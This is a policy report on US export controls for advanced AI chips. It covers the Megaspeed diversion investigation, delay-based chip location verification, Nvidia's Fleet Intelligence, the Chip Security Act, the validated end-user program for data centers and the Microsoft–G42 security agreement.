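Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list in the same month. Huang testified that the company's general counsel did so after some of Nvidia's inspections of shipments were blocked, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Yet The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate, kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months. Nvidia said the Commerce Department had given permission, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. In December 2025, Nvidia said an internal review of Megaspeed had found no evidence of diversion. Huang said a year later that the company still had no proof against Megaspeed but was continuing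 to investigate.

Malaysian officials had visited the data centers where Speedmatrix was a tenant, but after the case became front-page news, the trade ministry said the visits were routine and did not mean it had cleared the company. According to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*, Speedmatrix brings its own servers into the country. Importing them needs no permit, so the ministry had to work with customs to find out whether any had left again. Singapore police are examining whether servers shipped through the city to Malaysia were then sent elsewhere, contrary to the declarations. Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to inventory all its chips.

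By November 2026, BIS, Nvidia and the Malaysian government had all looked at Megaspeed or its affiliate, and none had published an account of where the chips were. The sampling calculation depends on already having an inventory, which Megaspeed has so far only promised. An inventory from the company's own lawyers will be useful only if investigators can compare it with the sellers' records.

The case drew wide attention for reasons that have no bearing on where the chips went. Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang led to his resignation on 12 November 2026 and an 11-day absence from the company. Press reports said that US intelligence suspected her of ties to Chinese intelligence, a claim Beijing rejects. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* cites a CNN report that officials disagreed about the evidence and that the attorney general said investigators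 had reached no conclusion.

BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List on 23 November (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). It cited a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion. *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that BIS made no finding that diversion had occurred. The Justice Department had announced no charges against Megaspeed by late November. One of the seven companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is reportedly an Alibaba subsidiary, and Alibaba says it never diverted restricted chips.

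Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued that the listing would have almost no effect on chips from Taiwan because BIS had left out a designation that extends such a listing to more foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* argues more convincingly that the listing does affect advanced chips. The worldwide foreign direct product rule already covers them, and BIS now reviews any license application for Megaspeed with a presumption of denial.

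### How a chip can prove where it is

Location verification would give investigators evidence about chips at sites that nobody has visited. The version that researchers discuss most measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. It relies on a feature of modern AI chips that lets them prove their identity cryptographically, and Transformer reports a successful demonstration with Nvidia's H100. The steps are:

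1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and keeps a matching public key, which can check the chip's signatures but can't create them.
2. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it.
4. The server stops the clock and uses the public key to check that the signature came from that chip.

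The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The round-trip time then sets a maximum distance to the chip, because no signal travels faster than light. Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum, and the message has to go there and back, so the chip can be at most 150 km away for each millisecond of round-trip time. Light in optical fiber travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which lowers the limit to about 100 km. The fiber figure is more realistic for ordinary internet traffic, but the vacuum figure is safer because radio links can be faster than fiber.

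Suppose Speedmatrix's chips should be in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and a server in Singapore gets a valid reply from one of them after 5 milliseconds. The chip is at most 750 km away, or 500 km if the signal went by fiber. It can't be in Shanghai, about 3,800 km from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds at the speed of light in a vacuum, and 38 in fiber.

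Ruling out all of mainland China and Hainan requires a faster reply, within about 13 milliseconds, because Sanya, on Hainan's south coast, is only about 2,000 km from Singapore. A chip that is actually in Johor should easily meet that limit over a decent connection.

The same test cannot prove that a chip is in China, because delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, though never nearer. Messages rarely take the most direct route, and networks get congested, so a chip in Jakarta might reply after 40 milliseconds. That would show only that the chip is within 6,000 km of the server, an area that includes both Jakarta and Shanghai. It would help to repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, and to install more servers so that at least one is close to each permitted site.

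### Limits of the distance test

Even a good result only places a chip within a large area. A 750 km radius around Singapore covers all of peninsular Malaysia and much of Sumatra. The test can show that a chip has not gone to China, but not that it is still in the data center that bought it. The servers that changed hands within Frankfurt in the earlier example would pass every distance test, and so would chips that a Malaysian data center rents to a customer in Beijing.

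The test works less well close to the Chinese border. Hanoi is within about 150 km of it, so a server there would need a reply within roughly a millisecond to rule out China. The chip's processing time can also make the test less precise. If a chip takes 10 milliseconds to produce its signature, and the server can't be sure how much of the delay came from signing, the radius within which the chip could be grows by 1,500 km.

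The scheme is only as reliable as the protection of the chip's secret key. If someone copied the key out of the chip, a computer in Singapore could sign on the chip's behalf while the chip worked in Shanghai. Researchers therefore want the key inside hardware that is hard to open or read. The operator of the landmark servers also has to be honest and keep an accurate record of which chip belongs to which customer.

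A chip can respond to a location check only when it has power and a network connection. A smuggler can keep a chip off the internet or not install the software that responds. Chips sold before any enrollment requirement existed are the hardest to check, because their owners may have no contractual duty to enroll them. Holders of smuggled chips have no contract with Nvidia.

Missing responses to location checks can still help BIS decide which site to inspect. If 504 of the 10,000 chips at the Malaysian site stopped responding in the same week, the cause might be a power failure, maintenance or a move to an isolated network. It might also be theft, so BIS would have a reason to send an officer to that site rather than another. Location checks could therefore raise the chance that BIS picks the right site, which is the weakest figure in the sampling example. The officer would also have a list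 of the chips to ask for, so she would not need to draw a sample.

### Nvidia's own software

In December 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool for customers to monitor how their chips perform across data centers. According to Infobae, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it planned to use it against smuggling.

It made that use official on 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's Senate hearing. According to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Nvidia will require "neoclouds" outside the United States to run the free software. Neoclouds, such as Megaspeed, specialize in renting out AI chips. Customers could then prove the identity and location of their equipment when BIS inspects it.

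TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes a small open-source program on each server that reads operating data and sends it to a cloud service run by Nvidia. The program works with Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, and with the two later generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Only the two later generations get the cryptographic proof that the components are genuine. For Hopper chips, which feature in several of the smuggling cases, Nvidia has to rely more on what the customer's machine reports.

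Nvidia has not explained how it will determine chips' locations during audits or when the requirement will start. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system uses communication delays as well as server data, which would make it a form of the distance test. Without a published error rate or the locations of Nvidia's servers, outsiders can't judge how well the system would show that a chip is not in China.

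The software covers more than 100,000 chips. A year earlier, an Nvidia spokesperson referred to "millions of controlled GPUs" in use, so this is probably at most 5 percent of them, although many of the rest are in the United States, where the new requirement does not apply. The requirement also applies only to neoclouds, so it does not cover a shell company that buys servers through a distributor and never rents them out, which is the route Grunewald describes as typical.

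Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has disclosed no enforcement procedures or penalties for customers who refuse. Nvidia eventually responded to blocked inspections at Megaspeed by ending sales to the company, and a seller can't do much more than that on its own.

### The Chip Security Act

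The Chip Security Act would make these voluntary measures mandatory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster sponsored a version in the House. That July, the White House called on the government in its AI Action Plan to explore location verification for advanced chips.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, shortly after the indictment in the Supermicro case. The committee's version would require chipmakers to verify that their products had not gone to forbidden places and to report credible signs of diversion. The Commerce Department would have a year to write rules for reporting unauthorized movements and changes of end user. According to ZDNet Korea, the bill would not require companies to build in tracking technology or a remote off switch. Companies could count some of their existing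 security practices toward compliance, and the commerce secretary could waive parts of the rules if they threatened American competitiveness.

Infobae, relaying an article in MIT Technology Review, lists three ways to comply: site inspections, sworn statements by companies, and chips that signal their location when they connect. A sworn statement adds little evidence if the company is already willing to lie to customs. According to the same article, signals from the chip are the hardest to evade, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research center at Georgetown University, concluded in September 2026 that they are also the cheapest. If the final rules let companies choose sworn statements instead, the law could pass and still produce little new evidence.

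By November 2026 the Senate had added the bill to its version of the annual defense authorization act, along with a bill on congressional oversight of chip exports and another on chipmaking equipment. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the administration had discussed the measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee and the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, agreed on 3 December. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the bill would make the Commerce Department require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. In early December 2026 it was not yet law, because both houses still had to pass the defense act, which Congress has passed every year for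 half a century.

### Objections from chipmakers and China

The chip industry's main objection was that the technology was not ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, wrote in March 2026 that the bill's requirements were new, unproven and potentially unworkable. Foster responded by telling MIT Technology Review that when he asked Nvidia's representatives in private whether they could comply, they said that of course they could. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account.

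Nvidia's announcement of 30 November weakens the industry's case more than Foster's story does, because the company now promises to verify chip locations for government audits. The industry can still make the narrower objection that a tool that works for customers who want to comply may not work against someone who wants to cheat. Nobody has published a large-scale test of whether such a tool works against cheating.

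Chipmakers also worry that foreign customers will not want hardware that sends information to an American company. China has objected more forcefully. In July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors and argued publicly that a kill switch would create a weakness for hackers to exploit.

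Supporters of the bill can answer that the distance test needs much less access than a back door. The chip signs a random number, and the server gets the chip's identity and response time. The server doesn't get information about what the chip is computing and can't turn it off. Customers can also read the code of Nvidia's open-source program, but not the code of the cloud service it connects to. According to Infobae, the bill would let officials locate diverted chips but not disable them.

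That answer holds for the present bill, but Foster has said he will propose a stricter one next year. Operators would need a license to run advanced processors, and each chip would have to confirm its license before connecting. That check would be much closer to what the Chinese regulator objected to, and foreign buyers who accept location checks today have some reason to ask what American lawmakers will want from the same hardware later.

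## What did the validated end-user program ask of foreign data centers?

Under the validated end-user (VEU) program, BIS vetted a foreign company once, put it on a public list, and then let suppliers send it certain controlled items without separate licenses. End-use checks and location verification, by contrast, usually deal with chips that a buyer already has. The VEU program covered companies in China and India from 2007. BIS extended it to data centers in October 2024 and abolished the data-center version in November 2026, apparently without ever approving one. The rules still show what US officials wanted to know before they trusted a foreign data center with large numbers of AI chips.

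### One approval instead of many licenses

Applying for a license takes an exporter time, and the outcome is uncertain. Each application also gives BIS a chance to refuse the sale or attach a condition. Under the VEU program, BIS gave up that chance in return for a detailed file on the buyer, written commitments about how it would use the goods, and a right to review its records afterward. A company that BIS turned down for the program could still buy under ordinary licenses.

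BIS opened the program to China in June 2007 and to India that October. Companies in China could use the goods only for civil purposes, while those in India could also use them for military purposes. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments decides which companies to approve. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, a copy of the committee's procedures, shows that approval takes a unanimous vote but removal takes only a majority. Adding a company to the Entity List takes a majority and removing one takes a unanimous vote, so on both lists a single department can block the decision that would make trade easier.

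Approvals covered specific sites as well as specific companies. In the list BIS printed in October 2024, the chip designer AMD could receive certain items at particular buildings in Shanghai and Beijing, and the equipment maker Applied Materials could receive them at depots in cities such as Wuxi and Wuhan, so an officer checking on the goods would have known where to go.

On-site reviews of validated end-users were supposed to make up for the license reviews that BIS had given up. GAO found in 2008 that Commerce had no agreement with China covering these on-site reviews, and the 2004 understanding on end-use visits did not settle the matter. GAO concluded that Commerce might therefore be unable to ensure that Chinese plants used American chipmaking equipment as intended. The two governments agreed on procedures for the reviews in January 2009, about 15 months after BIS approved the first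 companies.

A company could also keep its approval after the reasons for it no longer applied. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC was one of the first five companies that BIS approved in 2007, but in December 2020 BIS put it on the Entity List because of its ties to China's military industry. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) and the rules published with it removed some companies from the VEU program and added others to the Entity List on the same day.

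BIS has also withdrawn approvals for reasons unrelated to a company's conduct. BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) removed Samsung's and SK hynix's Chinese chip plants from the list, along with a plant in Dalian that Intel had sold to SK hynix. The change took effect on 31 December 2025. BIS called the plants' status a loophole that put American companies at a disadvantage, and did not accuse the plants of diverting anything. It said it would license the exports they needed to keep running, but not exports to expand or modernize them.

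The owners of those plants had invested billions of dollars before the US government changed the policy. A data center operator would have faced the same risk, since BIS could revise, suspend or revoke an approval at any time.

### Extending the program to data centers

BIS published the Data Center VEU rule in the Federal Register (2024) on 2 October 2024. BIS argued that some data centers in countries where advanced chips required an export license, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, were or could become secure enough to receive them. Data centers in China and the other D:5 countries could not apply, and a data center in Germany did not need to, because suppliers could already ship to it without a license. BIS expected only about ten applications.

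The older program continued under the name General VEU. The two versions differed in several ways:

| | General VEU | Data Center VEU |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible countries | China and India | Any country that needed a license for advanced chips, except those in D:5 |
| Eligible items | Items listed for each company | Most controlled items necessary for a data center, but no military "600 series" items |
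| Where the company could use them | Its own facility or one it effectively controlled | Its own authorized data center |
| Deliveries from within the country | Allowed | Only from another authorized site of the same operator |
| Regular reports by the company | None | Every six months |

The limit on deliveries within a country made the chips easier to trace. An approved operator could not use the program to buy second-hand servers from a local dealer, so every chip it received through the program had to cross a border, which would create shipping records.

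### The application

An applicant had to give BIS a list of its current and potential customers unless a law or exceptional circumstance prevented it. It also had to describe any business with organizations on US blacklists, including the Entity List and the Treasury Department's sanctions lists. Listing potential customers would have been much harder for a cloud provider that lets anyone open an account online than for a data center with a few large tenants.

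Much of the file concerned security. For each site, the applicant had to describe its physical protection, its controls on computer access, and its rules for which employees could have physical or computer access. It needed plans for cybersecurity, staff screening, logging and monitoring activity, and investigating incidents. Cloud providers also had to explain how they set up their systems for tenants and checked tenants' identities. The applicant had to describe its network, service providers and supply chain to help keep out equipment from prohibited vendors.

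The most unusual item was an account of how much computing power each end use required, which BIS could compare with later orders. If an applicant said that its tenants needed 2,000 chips for medical research and 3,000 for a language model, and then ordered 10,000, BIS could ask what the other 5,000 were for.

*Supplement No. 8 to Part 748*, which lists the required information, also let BIS ask for more during its review. BIS formally estimated that the paperwork would take 29.4 minutes per submission, but it used that figure for the whole licensing system, and it was far too short for this file.

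### The review and the host government

The same four departments that approved companies in China and India would decide on data centers. Under the regulation, they would consider the applicant's compliance record, its relationships with US and foreign companies, its ability to prevent "misuse and diversion of computing resources", and whether it agreed to on-site reviews by US officials. This assessment was broader than most end-use checks because it covered misuse, which can happen without the chips leaving the building.

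In its explanation of the rule, BIS wrote that an applicant's national government would also need to give the Commerce and State Departments assurances about the safe and secure use of the technology. On the host country, the regulation's eligibility criteria mentioned only its export controls and its support for multilateral export control regimes, which are agreements among supplier countries on what to restrict. BIS did not specify what the assurances had to contain.

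Even so, getting a host government's assurances before any visit was a better order than BIS had followed in China. A government that had already given assurances would have found it awkward to refuse a visit. The assurances could also have covered access to the site, which BIS officers have no power to demand.

### Fixed duties and added conditions

Some duties applied to every approved data center. The operator had to:

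- certify to each supplier, before the first shipment, how it would use the items and that it would follow the program's rules;
- keep the items at its own authorized sites and get specific permission before sending any abroad;
- keep them out of end uses that the EAR prohibit, such as work on chemical or biological weapons;
- report to BIS every six months;
- keep records and let BIS review them, on site if it asked;
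- tell BIS promptly about any material change to the facts in its application.

BIS would set all other requirements in the approval letter, based on the risks of each site. For example, a letter might require certain security measures, bar people working for companies or countries of concern from the data center, or limit how much computing power the operator could provide to them. The regulation gave no figure for that limit. Two data centers in the same city could therefore have had different rules for Chinese customers, and outsiders might not have known.

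All operators had a fixed duty to let BIS visit to examine records, including the certifications and half-yearly reports. BIS also gave a broader inspection, to check whether the operator was meeting its conditions, as an example of what a letter might require. The committee would have weighed an applicant's willingness to accept such visits, so BIS would probably have put the broader right in most letters. As a condition, however, it could legally vary from letter to letter.

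The regulation required an applicant's security plan to describe its guards, locks and network controls but set no minimum standard for them. But it treated everything in an application as a continuing statement of fact. An operator that promised round-the-clock monitoring and then dropped it without telling BIS would have broken the rules, even if its letter did not mention monitoring.

If BIS stopped requiring a license for a type of chip in the data center's country, the operator no longer had to meet the conditions attached to those chips. That makes sense for obsolete hardware, but a change in trade policy could also have ended security requirements at a data center still running thousands of powerful chips.

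### What the reports would have shown

An operator's half-yearly report was to cover, "as appropriate", its inventory of controlled items, when they arrived and who received them, how it was using its computing power, who its customers were, and what they used that power for. This would have given BIS information about cloud customers two years before its remote-access rule. BIS still held that renting out computing power was not an export, but it did not need to settle that legal question first, because an operator that wanted license-free chips would have agreed to disclose its customers.

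Companies that shipped chips to the data center from outside the United States also had to send BIS their own half-yearly reports, with the quantity and value of each type of item. Suppliers had to give the operator a written list of the contents of each shipment, and both had to keep it. The program would have given the officer in the sampling example the separate count from sellers needed to check the operator's list.

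Suppose the data center with 1,250 servers had been in Saudi Arabia and joined the program. If 63 servers went missing and the operator reported only 1,187, BIS could have found the gap by comparing the two reports, without sending anyone. If the operator falsely reported all 1,250, a visiting officer would probably have discovered this by checking the same random sample of 58 servers.

However, the reports would have been slow to reveal missing servers. The January to June report was due on 15 July, so BIS might not have learned until then about servers that disappeared on 2 January. Someone at BIS would also have had to compare the reports. The inspector general's audits give little reason to expect this to have happened on time, since BIS left some end-use checks open for more than a year.

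### Universal and national validated end-users

The Biden administration rewrote the program less than four months after creating it. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a license to export advanced chips almost anywhere and capped how many could go to most countries. It put the United States and 18 close partners, including Germany, Japan and Taiwan, in the top tier, arms-embargoed countries and Macau in the bottom tier, and most of the world in a middle tier. According to Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the rule relied mainly on caps on the number of chips and limits on the share of its chips that a company could place in each country.

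The rule split Data Center VEU into two types. A company headquartered in a top-tier country could apply for universal status. This single authorization would let it build data centers anywhere except in arms-embargoed countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. A company from any other country outside the arms-embargoed group could apply for national status, which covered specified locations. The applicant had to be the operator that owned the computing capacity, according to the official notice *New BIS License Types C76*.

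Universal status came with limits on location. A company had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in top-tier countries and could place no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. Suppose an American cloud provider owned the equivalent of a million H100s:

- at least 500,000 had to be in the United States;
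- at least 750,000, including those, had to be in top-tier countries;
- no more than 250,000 could be elsewhere, with at most 70,000 in any one country.

To use its whole allowance outside the top tier, the company would have had to spread the chips across at least four countries. No middle-tier country could have become the main base of a large American provider. Companies with national status were limited to a fixed number of chips rather than a share, and each could buy the equivalent of about 320,000 advanced chips over two years.

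These limits would be harder to check than ordinary diversion. An officer can detect diversion by asking to see a sample of the listed chips, since any that were sold will be missing. Chips that exceed a limit are not on the list. If the American provider declared 70,000 chips in Malaysia but had 80,000 there, every declared chip an officer asked to see would be in place. To find the excess, she would have to count everything in the building, including halls the operator had not mentioned, or rely on the sellers' records. Even a complete count in Malaysia would not establish the percentage, which depends on how many chips the company owns worldwide.

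Security requirements became more detailed when BIS wrote them into a new supplement no. 10 to part 748 of the EAR, which applied to both types. BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* required a company to have a credible plan to meet established physical, cyber and personnel security standards for large data centers, or a record of having met them. CustomsMobile's copy of the supplement includes a similar requirement on respect for human rights. The cybersecurity benchmark was FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest set of controls for cloud services that hold its unclassified data. Accepting a credible plan made sense for new operators, but BIS had to confirm later that they had carried it out.

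The program covered only companies that wanted large numbers of chips. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), orders equal to up to about 1,700 advanced chips needed no license and did not count against a country's cap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* gives the threshold as 26.9 million TPP, or about 15,800 TPP per chip, the figure for an H100. This exemption spared universities and hospitals a great deal of paperwork, but a smuggler could also have used it to avoid the VEU program by splitting orders among several shell companies, each buying fewer than 1,700 chips.

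### Why the program ended without a member

BIS lists approved companies in supplement no. 7 to part 748. In October 2024 it added a column to the list to distinguish data center authorizations from the older General authorizations, which included those of AMD and Applied Materials. BIS does not appear to have ever added a data center to the list.

Data centers had little time to get approved under the original program. The AI Diffusion Rule replaced its terms after 15 weeks, and an applicant would have needed assurances from its government and the agreement of all four US departments reviewing applications. Some press reports say Microsoft used the program to ship chips to the United Arab Emirates, but Microsoft has said it shipped them under individual export licenses.

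In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS argued that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with the many countries in the middle tier, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland. Morrison Foerster also points to protests from industry and US partners and allies. Microsoft had warned that customers in those countries might turn to Chinese suppliers if they could not count on getting American chips.

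Supporters of the rule also had a reasonable case. Caps on chip purchases gave governments and companies a reason to accept security standards they might otherwise have resisted, because vetting was worth more to an operator that would otherwise face a limit. Without the worldwide license requirement, a data center in most countries could buy the same chips without vetting, so the program could attract members only where ordinary buyers faced some obstacle.

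The May 2025 announcement did not formally repeal the text, so it stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. The contents list in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, still included the data-center guidelines in July 2026. That month, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that the administration no longer planned to replace the AI Diffusion Rule. The regulations still gave detailed instructions for joining the program, though it did not appear to be operating.

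The rule of 19 November 2026 removed these requirements. In it, BIS stated that the AI Diffusion Rule had "never been enforced". Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access* (2026) and Holland & Knight both list Data Center VEU among the provisions removed along with the AI Diffusion Rule. Neither lists General VEU, so the older program seems to still be in effect.

In July 2026, BIS used the VEU program's approach of approving buyers in advance for a single country. It created a separate list of organizations in the United Arab Emirates that could receive advanced chips without a license. Other companies there can ask to join by requesting an advisory opinion, which was also how data centers applied for VEU status. BIS judges each request partly on the company's compliance record.

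### What an inspector could have tested

No data center seems to have joined the program, so there are no inspection results to judge it by. For each duty, we can still ask what evidence an officer could have obtained from someone other than the operator.

| Duty or condition | Evidence an officer could check | What she would have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Keep chips at the authorized site | Sellers' reports, shipment lists, serial numbers | That the chips in a server match its case, unless she opens it |
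| Protect the site | Guards, locks, cameras, visitor logs | That protection is the same on other days |
| Keep out prohibited vendors | Network equipment in the building | What outside service providers use |
| Bar certain people | Staff lists, badges, user accounts | That nobody is secretly working for someone else |
| Report customers | Contracts, payments, company registers | That customers are not buying for others |
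| Limit computing power for some customers | Bills and records of which chips each tenant used | That the operator has not altered its records |
| Report how customers use computing power | The operator's description, power use | What the chips are actually computing |
| Stay within the 75 and 7 percent limits | Sellers' records for every country | That the company has no undeclared chips |

The inventory duty would have been the easiest to test, and BIS would also have known where to look. BIS expected about ten applicants. An annual visit to each would have added about half a percent to the 1,840 checks it completed in 2025. In the sampling example, a visit every year would have raised BIS's chance of discovering the missing servers from 9.5 to 95 percent.

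Those may not have been the right sites to visit. The program would have inspected only companies that agreed to inspection, and these were probably the least likely to cheat. A smuggler who sets up a shell company, imports a few hundred servers and disappears has no reason to invite four government departments to examine the company's customers. Inspecting vetted companies still matters, because they may later acquire new owners, dishonest employees or tenants who conceal who they are. If vetted companies held most of the world's advanced chips, BIS would also have fewer other shipments to worry about. The AI Diffusion Rule might have produced that result, but the 2024 program alone could not have.

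BIS would have had less leverage over an approved company once the company had received all the chips it wanted. An operator that expected to buy the next generation of chips would have had a strong reason to report honestly, since a majority of the committee could end its approved status. The rule included no way to take chips back, although BIS could still have fined the operator or put it on the Entity List.

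An officer could have only partly checked whether a data center met its duties concerning customers. She could compare the customer list with contracts and payments and look up who owned each company. But if a firm in Singapore rented 2,000 chips and let a company in Beijing use them, the data center's records might show only the Singapore firm, and the operator might not know about the Beijing company either.

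Officials would have relied almost entirely on the operator to report how customers used the chips. Power use offers a rough check on those reports. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 running at full load need about 7 megawatts, before counting the rest of the servers and the cooling. If the operator reported that half its chips were idle but its electricity bill suggested that nearly all were busy, an officer would have good reason to ask more questions. But the bill would be much the same whether the chips were training a medical model or a military one.

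Better evidence would have required someone other than the operator to keep or examine its activity logs. BIS asked applicants for a logging plan and mentioned third-party monitoring as one example of a security measure they might describe, but the regulation did not require such monitoring. BIS could have written it into an approval letter, but that would have depended on what the operator, its customers and the host government would accept.

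## What security conditions came with the Microsoft–G42 deal and later Gulf exports?

While the Data Center VEU program had no members, thousands of advanced AI chips went to the Gulf under security requirements that US officials settled with one company at a time, mostly in private. This began with Microsoft's 2024 investment in the Emirati company G42. A contract between the two companies covers security and customers, and BIS added conditions to the export licenses for the chips. Since July 2026, G42 and a short list of other recipients in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) have not needed those licenses.

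### G42 and its Chinese ties

G42 is an AI and cloud-computing company in Abu Dhabi chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. US officials feared that American technology sold to G42 would help China. In 2023 the CIA sent a veteran officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi to judge whether the United States could trust Sheikh Tahnoon with advanced AI, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Cold War*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation. Gannon became an informal go-between for the two governments.

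The House select committee on China later found that G42 had "extensive ties" to several Chinese companies involved in surveillance and military research, according to Axios' *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal*. US officials also had doubts about G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, because he had been associated with DarkMatter, an Emirati cybersecurity company that US investigators linked to surveillance.

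G42 responded by cutting some of these ties. *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, draws on interviews with G42 and Microsoft executives during a visit to the UAE in late 2024. A G42 representative said the company had sold its stakes in the Chinese firms ByteDance, xFusion and Honor in November 2023. G42 also said it had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, although much of it had already lost value. Microsoft officials said their own staff had watched workers remove Huawei equipment.

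The sale of the stakes is less convincing. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that they had gone to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment fund that Sheikh Tahnoon also oversees, and CSIS considered this more a reorganization than a divestment. The hardware probably matters more for the security of the chips, because a Huawei router inside a data center could give outsiders a way in, while a sister fund's stake in ByteDance mainly shows that Sheikh Tahnoon still has business interests in China.

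Microsoft announced in April 2024 that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42. Its president, Brad Smith, took a seat on G42's board.

### The intergovernmental assurance agreement

Microsoft and G42 signed a security agreement, called the intergovernmental assurance agreement, along with the investment. Despite its name, it is a contract between the companies, which Microsoft (2025) describes as a "binding framework between two private companies" developed in close consultation with the US and UAE governments. It requires each company to give security assurances to its own government, according to Asia Financial's *Microsoft Says UAE Deal Could See Transfer of US Chips, AI Tech*, and when the companies signed it, the two governments had no direct agreement on transfers of sensitive technology.

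Talal Al Kaissi, who runs G42's cloud subsidiary Core42, gave a different account in July 2026, saying that the UAE had signed the agreement (The National, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, 2026). Microsoft's description is more precise and matches the reports from 2024. Who signed matters because the US government can't sue to enforce a contract that it did not sign.

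Under the agreement, both companies must meet or exceed US standards in these areas:

- cybersecurity and physical security;
- export controls and technology transfer;
- data protection and responsible AI;
- know-your-customer checks.

Microsoft has not said which US standards it means, but its executives described a few terms to the press. G42 must find out who is using Microsoft's technology and may not let Chinese firms use it to train AI models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key U.S. chips and AI technology abroad* (2024). Microsoft keeps ownership of its technology even in data centers that G42 builds. CSIS cites a September 2024 Semafor report that the deal also bars G42 from using Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance. G42 must ask Microsoft before sharing the technology with other governments or armed forces.

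Little is known about the audits. Microsoft says it built a compliance system based on industry practice and auditing standards, but it has not named an auditor. Semafor reported that US Defense Department contractors audit the data centers Microsoft operates with G42, looking for weaknesses that China could exploit. If so, the contractors are the only known outside auditors, and none of their findings appear to be public.

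Microsoft has more leverage than most cloud providers if G42 breaks the agreement. If G42 let a Chinese company train a model on Microsoft's chips, for example, Microsoft could impose a financial penalty and take G42 to arbitration in London, without going through the Emirati courts. If G42 refused to pay, Microsoft could try to seize its assets in other countries. G42 has computing sites in France and several US states, so the threat is credible.

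Only Microsoft can use these remedies. It owns part of G42, sits on its board and rents data centers from G42's group, so a penalty would hurt its own investment. But BIS could take Microsoft off the list of companies that can receive advanced chips in the UAE without a license, which gives Microsoft a strong reason to punish a serious breach that BIS is likely to hear about. It has less reason to pursue a small breach that nobody else has noticed.

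Microsoft and G42 have not published their agreement. In May 2024, Michael McCaul, then the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the executive branch had not given Congress a comprehensive briefing on it. Microsoft says it consulted lawmakers and staff from both parties while drafting the agreement and changed it in response. Both accounts can be true, since Microsoft's consultations were not a government briefing.

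Smith told Reuters in May 2024 that Microsoft and G42 still had to work out how to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its answers. One option was a "vault within a vault", a physically separate part of the data center with its own entry restrictions.

### The licenses for Microsoft's data centers

Microsoft still needed export licenses to ship the chips. According to Axios' sources, BIS approved one in September 2024 for a Microsoft-operated facility in the UAE. The license required Microsoft to keep out personnel from D:5 countries, anyone on the Entity List, and anyone under Treasury Department sanctions. The restrictions covered people physically in China, the Chinese government, and employees of any organization headquartered there. The license also barred using the chips to train models for people from D:5 countries.

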